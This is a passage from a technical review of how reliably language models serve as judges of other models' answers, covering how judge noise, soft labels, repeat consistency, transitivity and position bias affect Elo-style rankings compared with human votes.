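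Kargi and Salinas then replaced the hard labels with soft ones, σ(β·s), where s is the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers and β is a number fitted to human votes. To keep the test fair, they rated each model using a β fitted only to votes that didn't involve that model. The mean error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 points, and the order of the models hardly changed. The soft labels slightly overcorrected, leaving the weakest quarter of models 12 points too high and the strongest 24 points too low.

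| Judge | Error with hard labels (Elo) | Error with soft labels (Elo) | Fitted β | Mean score difference | Human preference implied at that difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.4 | 17.1 | 0.36 | 2.08 | 68% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 55.9 | 15.7 | 0.54 | 1.55 | 70% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 48.2 | 21.0 | 0.38 | 1.56 | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.4 | 14.4 | 0.58 | 1.34 | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.0 | 13.6 | 0.60 | 1.62 | 73% |
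| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.9 | 24.5 | 0.41 | 1.49 | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.5 | 19.8 | 0.46 | 1.40 | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 0.50 | 1.51 | 68% |

The last column follows from the two before it. When a judge's scores for two answers differ by an average amount, people prefer the higher-scored answer only about two times in three, but a hard label treats that answer as certain to win.

Kargi and Salinas conclude that hard labels cause the stretching because they discard the size of the score difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because the human votes are hard labels too. One of their experiments also suggests that the size of the difference matters little for the distances. They replaced every win with the same soft label, 75% to the winner and 25% to the loser, regardless of the judge's scores. The mean error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for the score-based labels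 in the same test. The comparison favors the fixed label, because they chose 75% with hindsight as the best of five values. Still, it shows that shrinking every verdict by the same amount is enough to remove most of the stretching.

A 75/25 label has the same average effect on the fit as replacing half of the judge's verdicts with coin flips. These judges' verdicts therefore produce distances like the human ones once half of them are random. This suggests that hard labels from people produce less stretched distances because people's votes already contain more noise.

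The treatment of ties may also contribute. People declared a tie in about 40% of comparisons, while the judges' rates ranged from 13% to 47%. The Bradley–Terry fit counts a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls ratings together. Suppose people and a judge both prefer the stronger model in 75% of the comparisons where they pick a winner. The human votes, with 40% ties, would give a gap of 108 Elo points, while the judge's votes, with 13% ties, would give 162. So a judge can widen the rating gaps by declaring fewer ties. But at least one judge tied more often than people did and still produced wider gaps, so ties can't explain the pattern for every judge.

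### What the fitted β measures

The score differences help predict how people will vote. When both the judge and the person picked a winner, they agreed 53% of the time if the judge's scores were nearly equal and 85% of the time if the scores differed by more than four points. The fitted β converts the score difference into a probability. For Qwen3-32B, β = 1 gave a calibration error of 0.14, meaning the predicted agreement was off by 14 percentage points on average. The fitted value of 0.50 reduced the error to 0.03.

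β depends on the units of the scores, so a value below 1 does not by itself show that people are less sensitive than the judge, and a β of 0.50 does not mean they are half as sensitive. If a judge multiplied all its scores by ten, the fitted β would be a tenth as large and every prediction would stay the same. Kargi and Salinas tested this by asking three of the judges to score on different scales. The fitted values were between 4.4 and 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and between 0.04 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 100.

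β is the slope of the human choice curve when it is plotted against differences in the AI judge's scores. A low β can mean that people are noisy, that the judge's scores are unreliable measures of quality, or that the scores are spread widely. A change in β is more informative when the judge and the scale stay the same. On a collection of French-language votes, β fell to 0.14 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.13 for Qwen3-32B, and agreement with people hardly rose with the score difference. The judges' scores had lost most of their relation to the votes. In this case, soft labels reduced the error in the distances but lowered the rank correlation from 0.85 to 0.66 for one judge and from 0.81 to 0.58 for the other.

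### Why a less noisy judge stretches the scale

A simple calculation shows how differences in noise change the distances. Suppose the quality of each model's answers has a standard deviation of 1, and model A's average quality is D higher than model B's. The difference in quality between an answer from A and one from B then has a mean of D and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. A judge that always recognizes the better answer prefers A's with probability Φ(D/1.41).

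People read the same answers, but their perception of each one adds independent noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. Each perceived quality has a variance of 2, so the perceived difference has a standard deviation of √(2 + 2) = 2, and people prefer A's answer with probability Φ(D/2). A researcher who calculates gaps from the votes will find smaller gaps for people than for the judge, by a factor of 2/1.41 ≈ 1.41.

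If D is 1.41, the judge prefers A 84% of the time and people prefer it 76% of the time. These rates correspond to Elo gaps of 290 points for the judge and 200 for people. Both rank A first, so a rank correlation would not show the difference.

A perfect judge is the extreme case. Real judges misread quality, and their errors flatten the curve just as human noise does. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of e and people's noise has a standard deviation of h, then

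judge's gap ÷ human gap = √((1 + h²) / (1 + e²))

The judge stretches the scale when e is smaller than h and compresses it when e is larger.

| Size of the judge's errors (e) | Judge prefers A | Judge's gap (Elo) | Human gap (Elo), h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 290 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 257 | 200 |
| 1 | 76% | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 67% | 125 | 200 |

The errors here include misreadings that a judge makes consistently as well as changes in how it reads the same answers from one time to the next. Stretching is therefore a sign that the judge's errors of all kinds are small compared with the noise in human votes. It is not a sign that the judge gives the same verdict each time.

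Kargi and Salinas's results for committees fit this model. They took the most frequent verdict of all eight judges on each pair, which should cancel some of the individual judges' errors. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 for the average single judge to 0.96 for the committee, but the mean error in the distances also rose, from 47.6 to 56.0 Elo points. The uncertainty ranges of the two errors overlap, so the increase could be due to chance. Still, committee voting clearly did not correct the stretching, which is what we would expect if the stretching came from too little noise.

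The model assumes that a judge's errors don't depend on which model wrote the answer. If they do, a judge can stretch the scale without being less noisy than people. Suppose a judge's errors are as large as people's (e = 1), but it also overrates A's answers by 0.59 on average because A writes more confidently. The apparent difference between the models is then 2 instead of 1.41, and the judge prefers A 84% of the time, as the perfect judge does. The maths judges that favoured stronger models' wrong solutions may have had this kind of bias. Win rates alone can't distinguish a less noisy judge from one that overrates strong models.

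### Decisiveness

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, had already found the same exaggeration in a larger set of older judges. They tested eight reward models and ten language models. Each language model judged answers in four ways: giving a score from 0 to 100, choosing one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", stating whether an answer was good (with the probability of "yes" as the score), and comparing the answer with one from an early GPT-4 model. The resulting 48 judges scored 63 models' answers to 500 questions.

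The researchers then calculated how often each judge scored one model's answer above another's, and compared these win rates with human ones from Chatbot Arena for 968 pairs of models. Some judges' win rates were consistently more extreme. Where people preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this "decisiveness" and measured it by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts human win rates into the judge's. The curve's one parameter, α, is 1 if the judge's win rates match the human ones and larger if they are more extreme. At α = 2, for example, a human win rate of 80% becomes 90%.

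Moving from 80% to 90% increases the gap by a factor of about 1.5 in Thurstone's model. If lower noise were the only cause and the judge made no errors, the noise in people's perception would need a standard deviation about 1.15 times that of the natural variation in a model's answers. Any errors by the judge would raise that figure. This is a lot of noise, though plausible for a crowd of anonymous voters with different tastes. A bias towards strong models would reduce the amount required.

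Gera and colleagues consider both explanations. Human votes come from many people with different preferences, which makes the win rates less extreme, and judges may use shortcuts to recognize answers from strong models. The researchers lean towards shortcuts because the judges differed so much in decisiveness, but say they can't settle the question. Those differences are weak evidence for shortcuts, since judges would also differ in decisiveness if some made larger errors than others. More decisive judges tended to rank the models better (a correlation of 0.55), but either clearer perception or a bias towards the models that really are stronger could explain this.

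Judges' decisiveness also depended on how the researchers asked for a judgment. Judges were usually most decisive when they chose a verbal label. When the score was the probability of "yes", they did not exaggerate, and some had an α below 1. Ties may explain part of this. With only five verbal labels to choose from, judges produced especially many ties, which Gera and colleagues left out of the win rates. If a judge ties on close pairs, leaving them out makes its win rate more extreme, because the remaining pairs are clearer.

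Another weakness of the comparison is that the judges and the human voters saw different questions. The public voting data did not include the text, so the researchers used a set designed to resemble the Chatbot Arena questions. Kargi and Salinas's judges read the same answers as the voters and still exaggerated. One of the two studies also counted ties as half a win, while the other dropped them. The exaggeration is therefore unlikely to come only from mismatched questions or from one way of handling ties.

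### Giving each judge its own sensitivity

Instead of comparing each judge with people, a researcher can put several judges on a common scale and estimate how sensitive each one is. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, did this by adding one parameter per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(κₖ·(q₁ − q₂))

The qualities q₁ and q₂ are the same for every judge, but each judge k has its own sensitivity κₖ. (The paper equivalently divides by a "discriminator" instead of multiplying by κ.) The method estimates all the qualities and sensitivities together from the probabilities the judges assign to each choice, without human labels.

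A single judge's choices depend only on the product of κ and the quality gap, so this extra parameter is useful only when there are several judges. Because the answers' qualities are the same for every judge, the sensitivities are on a common scale, and the ratio between two judges' sensitivities is meaningful.

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight small open-weight models that compared summaries of news articles. A judge's estimated sensitivity correlated at 0.72 with how well its ranking matched human scores, though with only eight judges the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.95. Sensitivity correlated more strongly, at 0.90, with logical consistency, as judges with a low κ more often preferred A to B, B to C and then C to A. Using a separate sensitivity for each judge slightly improved the rank correlation between the combined ranking and the human scores,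 from 0.494 to 0.505.

These sensitivities are relative to the AI judges' common scale, not a human one. If most judges favored long summaries, the fitted qualities would include length, and a judge unaffected by length would appear insensitive. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. They used the human scores only to check the results. Entering the human raters as one more "judge" would put their κ on the same scale as the AI judges', so their sensitivities could be compared.

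Another limit of using a single κ per judge is that a judge with unusual tastes looks the same as a noisy one. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*. They model the log-odds of a choice as the judge's sensitivity multiplied by the gap in consensus quality, plus a term for that judge's lasting preference for certain kinds of answer.

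They illustrate this with three invented judges, a programming expert and two generalists, who compare a correct but terse piece of code with a polished one that contains a fatal bug. The expert prefers the correct code 62% of the time, while the generalists prefer it 15%. All three are equally sensitive to the consensus, so no choice of κ can explain the reversal. If judges can differ only in κ, the model has to treat the expert's verdicts on this pair as noise. Pooling the votes gives the correct code a win rate of 31%.

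On four real datasets of judgments, Yu and colleagues found that their model predicted unseen choices better than models that gave all judges the same curve or let them differ only in sensitivity. It also did better on near-ties. This suggests that some of what looks like low sensitivity in AI judges is a stable difference in preference.

### Narrow scores alongside lopsided win rates

Gera and colleagues also found that judges that could give any score from 0 to 100 mostly used a few values, so many answers received the same score. This looks like the opposite of exaggeration. Similarly, Kargi and Salinas's judges put an average of only 1.3 to 2.1 points between two answers on a scale spanning nine points. The same judges thus compressed their scores even though they exaggerated the gaps between Elo ratings.

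This is possible because a win rate depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the difference. Suppose one judge gives the stronger model 84 and the weaker one 82 on every question. The scores are only two points apart, but the stronger model wins every time, which corresponds to an infinite Elo gap. Another judge gives the stronger model 90 and the weaker one 50 on 60% of questions, and the reverse on the rest. The average difference is eight points, but the stronger model wins only 60% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 70 Elo points.

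The win rate depends on the average score difference relative to how much that difference varies from question to question. Compressing all the scores shrinks both equally, so the win rate stays the same unless rounding turns small differences into ties. The judges that used the probability of "yes" as their score gave scores mostly close to 0 or 1, yet their win rates were the least exaggerated. An AI judge may therefore appear to understate quality gaps if a developer records its scores, and to overstate them if the developer records its picks.

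### Near-equal pairs under a checkable yardstick

Human votes are an imperfect measure of whether a judge exaggerates, because they contain the noise being studied. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) used task success instead. They tested 25 AI agents on simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. A largely automatic check determined whether each conversation achieved what the customer wanted, for example by inspecting the final state of the database. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the same conversations and scored the quality of service, prioritizing following company policy and resolving the task.

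The judge's average scores ranked the agents almost as their success rates did, with a correlation of 0.94, but this match came mainly from pairs of agents that were far apart. The judge put the worse agent first in fewer than 1% of pairs whose success rates differed widely, but in 31% of pairs whose rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. GPT-5.4 made this mistake in 30% of close pairs and GPT-5.5 in 39%. These figures are rough, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.8 runs from 12% to 50%.

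The judges could still partly tell the agents apart, since a coin flip would be wrong in half of the close pairs. However, each agent's score was an average over roughly 150 conversations, which removes much of the noise in individual verdicts. The judge was less reliable on single conversations. It would score a randomly chosen successful conversation higher than a randomly chosen failed one about 73% of the time, counting ties as half.

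The high overall correlation is therefore a poor guide to how a judge performs on difficult comparisons. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a similar result by Brocai and Becker, who found that disagreements in text ranking are concentrated in pairs with small quality gaps, which limits their effect on the ranking. A developer ranking very different models can tolerate such errors, but they matter more in a training set made mostly of close pairs.

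Bodhwani and colleagues don't report how often people would misrank agents that are nearly equal. They had three people rate 150 of the conversations for satisfaction, but these ratings had almost no connection with task success. Of the conversations that satisfied the raters, 57.5% had failed, about the same as the failure rate in the whole sample. The human curve was therefore flat when measured by task success, while the judge's rose. This difference probably came more from the question asked than from who was rating. When another AI judge rated only how satisfying a conversation felt, without seeing the task or the agent's actions in the database, it distinguished success from failure no better than chance.

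## Whether a judge repeats its own verdicts

Only repeated verdicts on the same pair can separate a rater's inconsistency from a stable difference in taste. The simplest measure of repeat noise is the probability that two verdicts differ when the rater, the question, the answers and their order stay the same. If a rater picks the first answer with probability p each time, two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is zero for a rater who always picks the same answer, 37.5% for one who picks one answer three times out of four, and 50% for one who flips a coin.

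### What changes between one verdict and the next

When people contradict an earlier verdict, the cause is usually attention, memory or mood. They may skim a paragraph they read closely last time, forget a standard they applied an hour ago, or feel more generous. Memory can also hide the noise, because people who remember their first verdict tend to repeat it. A language model has no memory of earlier requests unless the developer puts them in the prompt, so its earlier verdicts don't otherwise affect the next one.

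The most obvious source of variation in a model is random sampling. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the draw is. For a judge that replies with a single letter, A or B,

P(A) = σ(ln(odds of A) / T)

If the odds are three to one in favor of A, the judge picks A 75% of the time at temperature T = 1 and 90% of the time at T = 0.5. Lowering the temperature has the same effect on the choice curve as raising the sensitivity κ. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable word instead of drawing one at random.

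A judge's verdicts can still vary because of how a company runs the model. Its servers process many requests together, and the grouping can change how the last digits of a calculation round. Rounding changes which word the model picks only when two words are almost equally probable. But a judge that explains itself before choosing writes many words, and one early difference can lead to a different verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points out that companies also update the models they host, sometimes without announcing it.

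Temperature zero doesn't remove the effect of prompt wording either. A developer who always uses the same prompt won't notice this effect, because it pushes the verdict on a given pair the same way every time. Another developer, with an equally sensible prompt, may get the opposite verdict. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. At temperature zero, a judge rates the same answers using the original prompt and three trivially altered ones, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. The paper's statistical model assumes that each answer has one fixed quality but gives each version of the prompt its own rating thresholds and steepness, so it can distinguish a typo that makes the judge harsher from one that makes it less sensitive to quality.

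### Fifty runs on the same pair

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. The test was deliberately hard because both answers in each pair were good. The flip rate of a pair is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6%, but few pairs were close to the average. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about three in ten pairs never flipped. For each judge, 8 of the 29 pairs had a flip rate above 20%.

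Yagubyan concludes that about one verdict in seven would change on a second run. The true figure is higher, because the first run can also give the unusual verdict. Given how widely the flip rates vary, two runs would differ on roughly 18% of pairs.

Flip rates were often high where the judge, scoring each answer separately, gave the two almost the same score. Any noisy choice curve behaves this way near a quality gap of zero, although Yagubyan calls it a paradox that a judge names a winner when its own scores hardly differ.

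At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the way OpenAI runs the models. But the order of the answers varied at random between runs, apparently in this test too, so a judge that favoured whichever answer came first would also seem to flip. One pair had a flip rate of 50%, about what such a judge would produce. In a separate test, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since each majority came from only 20 runs.

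Yagubyan recommends running a judge many times and taking the majority verdict. On average, 11 runs were enough to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. Repetition helps least on close calls, where the judge's verdicts vary most. If a judge picks an answer 55% of the time, the majority of 11 runs still goes to the other answer 37% of the time.

Majority voting also discards information that reward learning needs. If a judge picks an answer 75% of the time, the majority of 11 runs favours that answer 97% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry fit would infer a quality gap of 3.3 instead of 1.1. Running the judge once at temperature zero is more extreme, because a 55% preference and a 99% preference both become certainties. A developer can keep the size of the gap by recording the share of runs each answer won as a soft label.

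### Easier and harder comparisons

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found even more noise between repeated runs. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases, so two runs differed in at least 26% of cases on average.

Norman and colleagues also used MT-Bench, but at temperature zero, and their judges were much more consistent. They ran 17 judges three to five times on every pair, with caching switched off so that no run could return a stored reply. Two runs gave the same verdict 94.4% of the time on average. The paper labels this figure Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, but the values fit a plain agreement rate. Temperature is probably one reason for the difference. They cite earlier tests in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature zero but as few as 70% at a temperature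 of 1.

On JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct, average agreement between runs fell to 91.3%. GLM-5 dropped from 93.4% to 84.0%, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed level, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 95.8% to 97.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also matched about 96% of JudgeBench's labels. JudgeBench pairs are probably easy for a judge that can tell which answer is correct, while many MT-Bench pairs have no clear winner. Consistency seems to depend on how large a difference in quality the judge sees between the answers, rather than on how difficult the question is.

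*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) has the newest figures. In October 2026, the researchers sent each of their judges the same 972 comparisons twice. The comparisons include factual questions, where both answers reach the correct result but one is deliberately less clear, and user questions, which are more varied and where the better answer is often less obvious.

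| Judge | Temperature | Same verdict twice, user questions | Same verdict twice, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | provider's default | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | provider's default | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | provider's default | 90.7% | 99.2% |

All five judges repeated their verdicts more often on the factual questions. Even at temperature zero, Qwen3.8-27B changed about one verdict in eleven on the user questions, while GPT-6.1 Sol changed fewer than one in fifty at its default setting. Three of the five judges don't accept a temperature setting.

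People seem to repeat their own verdicts much less often than AI judges do, based on the retest after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. But that test used different pairs of answers from those the AI judges saw, and it had only ten participants.

### SAGE and its human baseline

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave people and AI judges the same test, called SAGE. It has 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different strength wrote the answers in the easy version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question.

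SAGE measures consistency in two ways. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs for which the judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places. IPI includes both repeat noise and any effect of the order. Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change for them all to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

For the human baseline, 20 graduate students judged the answers to 50 of the questions. The table shows results for the students and four of the 13 AI judges.

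| Rater | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.160 | 0.460 | 2.49 | 7.76 |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Every rater became less consistent when the answers were more alike. Seven of the AI judges had a lower IPI than the people on the easy version, but only three did on the hard one.

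Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that nobody could repeat a verdict from memory. The human IPI therefore measures disagreement between two people as well as any noise within one. The results can't show that people struggle to keep their preferences consistent, although Feng and colleagues take them as evidence of this. An IPI of 0.332 means that two people agreed on about 67% of the hard pairs. In earlier studies that Feng and colleagues cite, two people agreed 63% and 66% of the time, so ordinary differences in taste could explain all of the disagreement, and each student may have been perfectly consistent.

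The AI figures don't isolate repeat noise either, because a judge that always picks the first answer would have an IPI of 1 without ever changing its verdict on an identical prompt. Feng and colleagues ran the whole test ten times with two Qwen models and found that the average scores barely moved. The averages are therefore reliable, but the individual verdicts may not be, because a judge that chose at random would get an IPI close to 0.5 on every run.

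SAGE therefore fairly compares one AI judge with a group of people, which is useful to a developer replacing a group with a single judge. It doesn't establish whether a person or a model is more likely to repeat a verdict. It also covers only AI judges from 2024 and 2025.

### When preferences go round in a circle

A judge's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Reward models can represent only transitive preferences, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

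Noise alone can produce such circles. If three answers are equally good and the judge tosses a coin for each pair, two of the eight possible outcomes are circles, so circles occur 25% of the time. If A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a circle in 11% of cases. At 90% each, the figure drops to 2%. Circles should therefore become more common as the answers become more alike, even when the choices are based on a consistent ranking.

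Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgments violated transitivity more often when the models it compared were similar in strength. They compared models three at a time on the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set, showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results. The judgments violated transitivity on 3.98% of instructions when the three models differed greatly in strength, and on 8.45% when all three were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% however far apart the models were, a little below the 25% that coin flips would produce, as we would expect from a judge with almost no sensitivity to quality.

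Both judges ran at temperature zero, so random draws can't explain the violations. A judge with no repeat noise can still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A if its errors depend on which two answers it is comparing. If it always overrates A by the same amount, A moves up, but the verdicts still fit a ranking. If it weighs accuracy when comparing A with B and style when comparing B with C, the verdicts may not fit any ranking. Feng and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When they had a judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair, IPI fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%.

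Some apparent violations are not errors. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models compare school texts by readability and student essays by quality. They counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the texts, and found no strict circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In most violations, the judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C. Two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one, so a sensible judge that only notices differences above some threshold would do the same.

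There is less evidence about people, but SAGE's two measures allow a rough comparison. Each pair with contradictory verdicts needs at least one change before the verdicts fit a ranking, so with 15 pairs per question, TOV is at least 15 times IPI. Anything above that minimum comes from conflicts between different pairs. On the hard version, this excess was 1.5 changes per question for the people, compared with 0.2 for Qwen3-235B and at most 0.9 for any AI judge.

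This doesn't mean that individual people are less transitive than AI judges, because verdicts pooled from several people can form a circle even when each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose one person ranks the answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. If the first compares A with B, the second B with C and the third C with A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A single AI judge avoids this kind of conflict between raters, which should make its labels easier for a reward model to fit.

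### Consistent but wrong

A program that always picks the longer answer would score zero, the best possible score, on both of SAGE's measures. Its verdicts never change on a second run or when the answers swap places, and they are always transitive because lengths have an order. But if length is unrelated to quality in the dataset, the program has no sensitivity to quality.

Feng and colleagues nevertheless propose SAGE as a stand-in for accuracy. They argue that contradictory verdicts can't all be right, so TOV sets a minimum on the number of errors. This is true, but a judge with a TOV of zero can still make any number of errors. They also report a rank correlation of 0.88 between TOV and error rates on human-labelled questions across their 13 judges. The correlation probably arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so it may not hold for a judge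 trained to be consistent.

Some individual judges don't fit the pattern. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B repeated 97.9% of its verdicts on JudgeBench, more than any other judge, but matched only 64.5% of the correct labels, partly because it strongly preferred the answer in one position. MiniMax M2.7 repeated 87.8% of its verdicts and matched 86.8% of the labels, so a developer choosing between the two on consistency alone would pick the much less accurate judge.

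Lukassen and colleagues mainly study typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Six of the eight they tested repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on the user questions. But a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had an emotional tone.

To measure such biases, a researcher adds an irrelevant cue to the prompt and counts how many verdicts change. Some verdicts would have changed without the cue, so Lukassen and colleagues also send the original prompt twice. They measure bias as CR − RR, where CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the original prompt is repeated, and RR is the share that stay the same when the cue is added.

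This slightly understates the effect, because a chance flip can undo a flip that the cue caused. Suppose the cue flips a share q of the verdicts, and chance independently flips a share r = 1 − CR. With only two possible verdicts, a verdict ends up different if exactly one of the two flips it:

1 − RR = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r

Subtracting r from both sides gives CR − RR = q(1 − 2r), and therefore

q = (CR − RR) / (2·CR − 1)

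In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, chance flips 10% of verdicts and the cue flips 20%. The researcher sees 26% flipped, 18% by the cue alone and 8% by chance alone. Subtracting the 10% leaves 16%, and dividing by 0.8 recovers the true 20%. Lukassen and colleagues prefer the simple difference, 16% here, because chance and the cue probably both act mainly on close calls. In that case they are not independent, and the corrected estimate can be too high or too low.

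Correcting for chance can change which judge looks better. By the raw share of unchanged verdicts, the typical typed decision model was more robust than the typical 2026 language-model judge in eight of eleven bias tests. After Lukassen and colleagues subtracted the changes that also occur when a judge is simply asked again, the typed model was more robust in only three.

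## Position bias and near-equal pairs

The order in which a judge reads two answers can determine which one it picks, even though order has nothing to do with quality. This effect can be highly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B, the most consistent judge in the tests by Norman and colleagues, often changed its verdict when the answers swapped places.

### When a swap reverses the verdict

Without lapses, the choice curve with a position shift b is P(first answer wins) = σ(κ·d + b). If answer X is better than answer Y by a gap g, the log-odds that the judge prefers X are κg + b when X comes first and κg − b when X comes second.

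Now remove the random noise, so that the judge picks X whenever these log-odds are above zero. If b is positive, X always wins from the first position. From the second position it wins only if κg is larger than b. Swapping the answers therefore reverses the verdict exactly when

g < b/κ

If a judge favours the second answer, b is negative and its absolute value is used instead. With sensitivity κ = 1 and position bias b = 2, swapping the answers does not change the judge's choice at a gap of 2.20, but does at a gap of 1.10. For a judge with the same b and twice the sensitivity, swapping changes the choice only below a gap of 1.

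Real judges also flip by chance. With no shift at all, a judge changes its verdict after a swap as often as when it simply judges the same pair again. A high flip rate is therefore weak evidence of position bias. The direction of the flips is much more informative. A flip means that the judge picked the same position twice, and the odds of "first twice" against "second twice" are

e^(κg + b) · e^(−κg + b) = e^(2b)

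The quality gap cancels, so b is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of flips towards the first position to flips towards the second. A judge with 30 flips towards the first position and 10 towards the second has a b of about 0.55, however close the pairs were in quality. This assumes that the two verdicts on each pair are independent and that b is the same for every pair.

### Averaging the two orders

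The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. This removes the sideways shift, because X gains as much from coming first as it loses from coming second. But it also flattens the curve. At a gap of zero, the averaged curve rises with slope κ·σ(b)·(1 − σ(b)), compared with κ/4 for an unbiased judge, so the slope falls to a fraction

4·σ(b)·(1 − σ(b))

of its unbiased value. For b = 2 this is 42%. For b = 0.41, where the judge picks the first of two equal answers 60% of the time, it is 96%, so a mild position bias does little harm once both orders are in the data.

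The table shows the effect for κ = 1 and b = 2. The last column gives the gap that a Bradley–Terry fit would assign to the averaged win rate.

| True gap | X wins, no shift | X wins, X first | X wins, X second | Average of both orders | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 75% | 96% | 29% | 62% | 0.50 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 99% | 55% | 77% | 1.19 |
| 4.60 | 99% | 99.9% | 93% | 96% | 3.31 |

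Small gaps shrink by more than half and large ones by about a quarter, so the inferred gaps for successive steps no longer sum to the inferred gap for the whole. If A is 1.10 better than B and B is 1.10 better than C, the averaged votes imply 0.50 for each step, or 1.00 in total, but 1.19 for A against C. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that when b is not zero, no set of Bradley–Terry scores can in general reproduce the averaged rates exactly. They add that the best approximation may still be close, since over a limited range of gaps the averaging roughly rescales them.

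In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, DPO had trouble with simulated raters whose choices followed the same kind of curve. An AI judge with a large shift from position bias, whose choices are averaged over both answer orders, would be a real case of that problem.

A developer who has the judge's probabilities can avoid the flattening by averaging log-odds instead. In the first row, the log-odds are 3.10 with X first and −0.90 with X second. Their mean is 1.10, the true gap. This doesn't work when the judge gives only one hard verdict per order, because a verdict of 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds.

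### Testing whether flips concentrate on close pairs

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of the answers shown to several early judges and found that most of them favoured the first position. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, extended the test to 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and more than 150,000 judgments. Their main measure, position consistency, is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. Consistency depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on length. The favoured position varied between tasks, even for the same judge.

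The shift model predicts the link with the quality gap, but this study is weaker support for it than it seems, because part of the link comes from how the gap was calculated. Shi and colleagues had no outside measure of quality, so they used the judge's own verdicts and defined the gap as the distance of a model's win rate from 50%. They counted each flipped pair as half a win. If a judge flips on 40% of pairs, each model gets 20 percentage points from those pairs, so its win rate must fall between 20% and 80%. If the judge flips on every pair, the measured gap is zero, however much the answers differ in quality.

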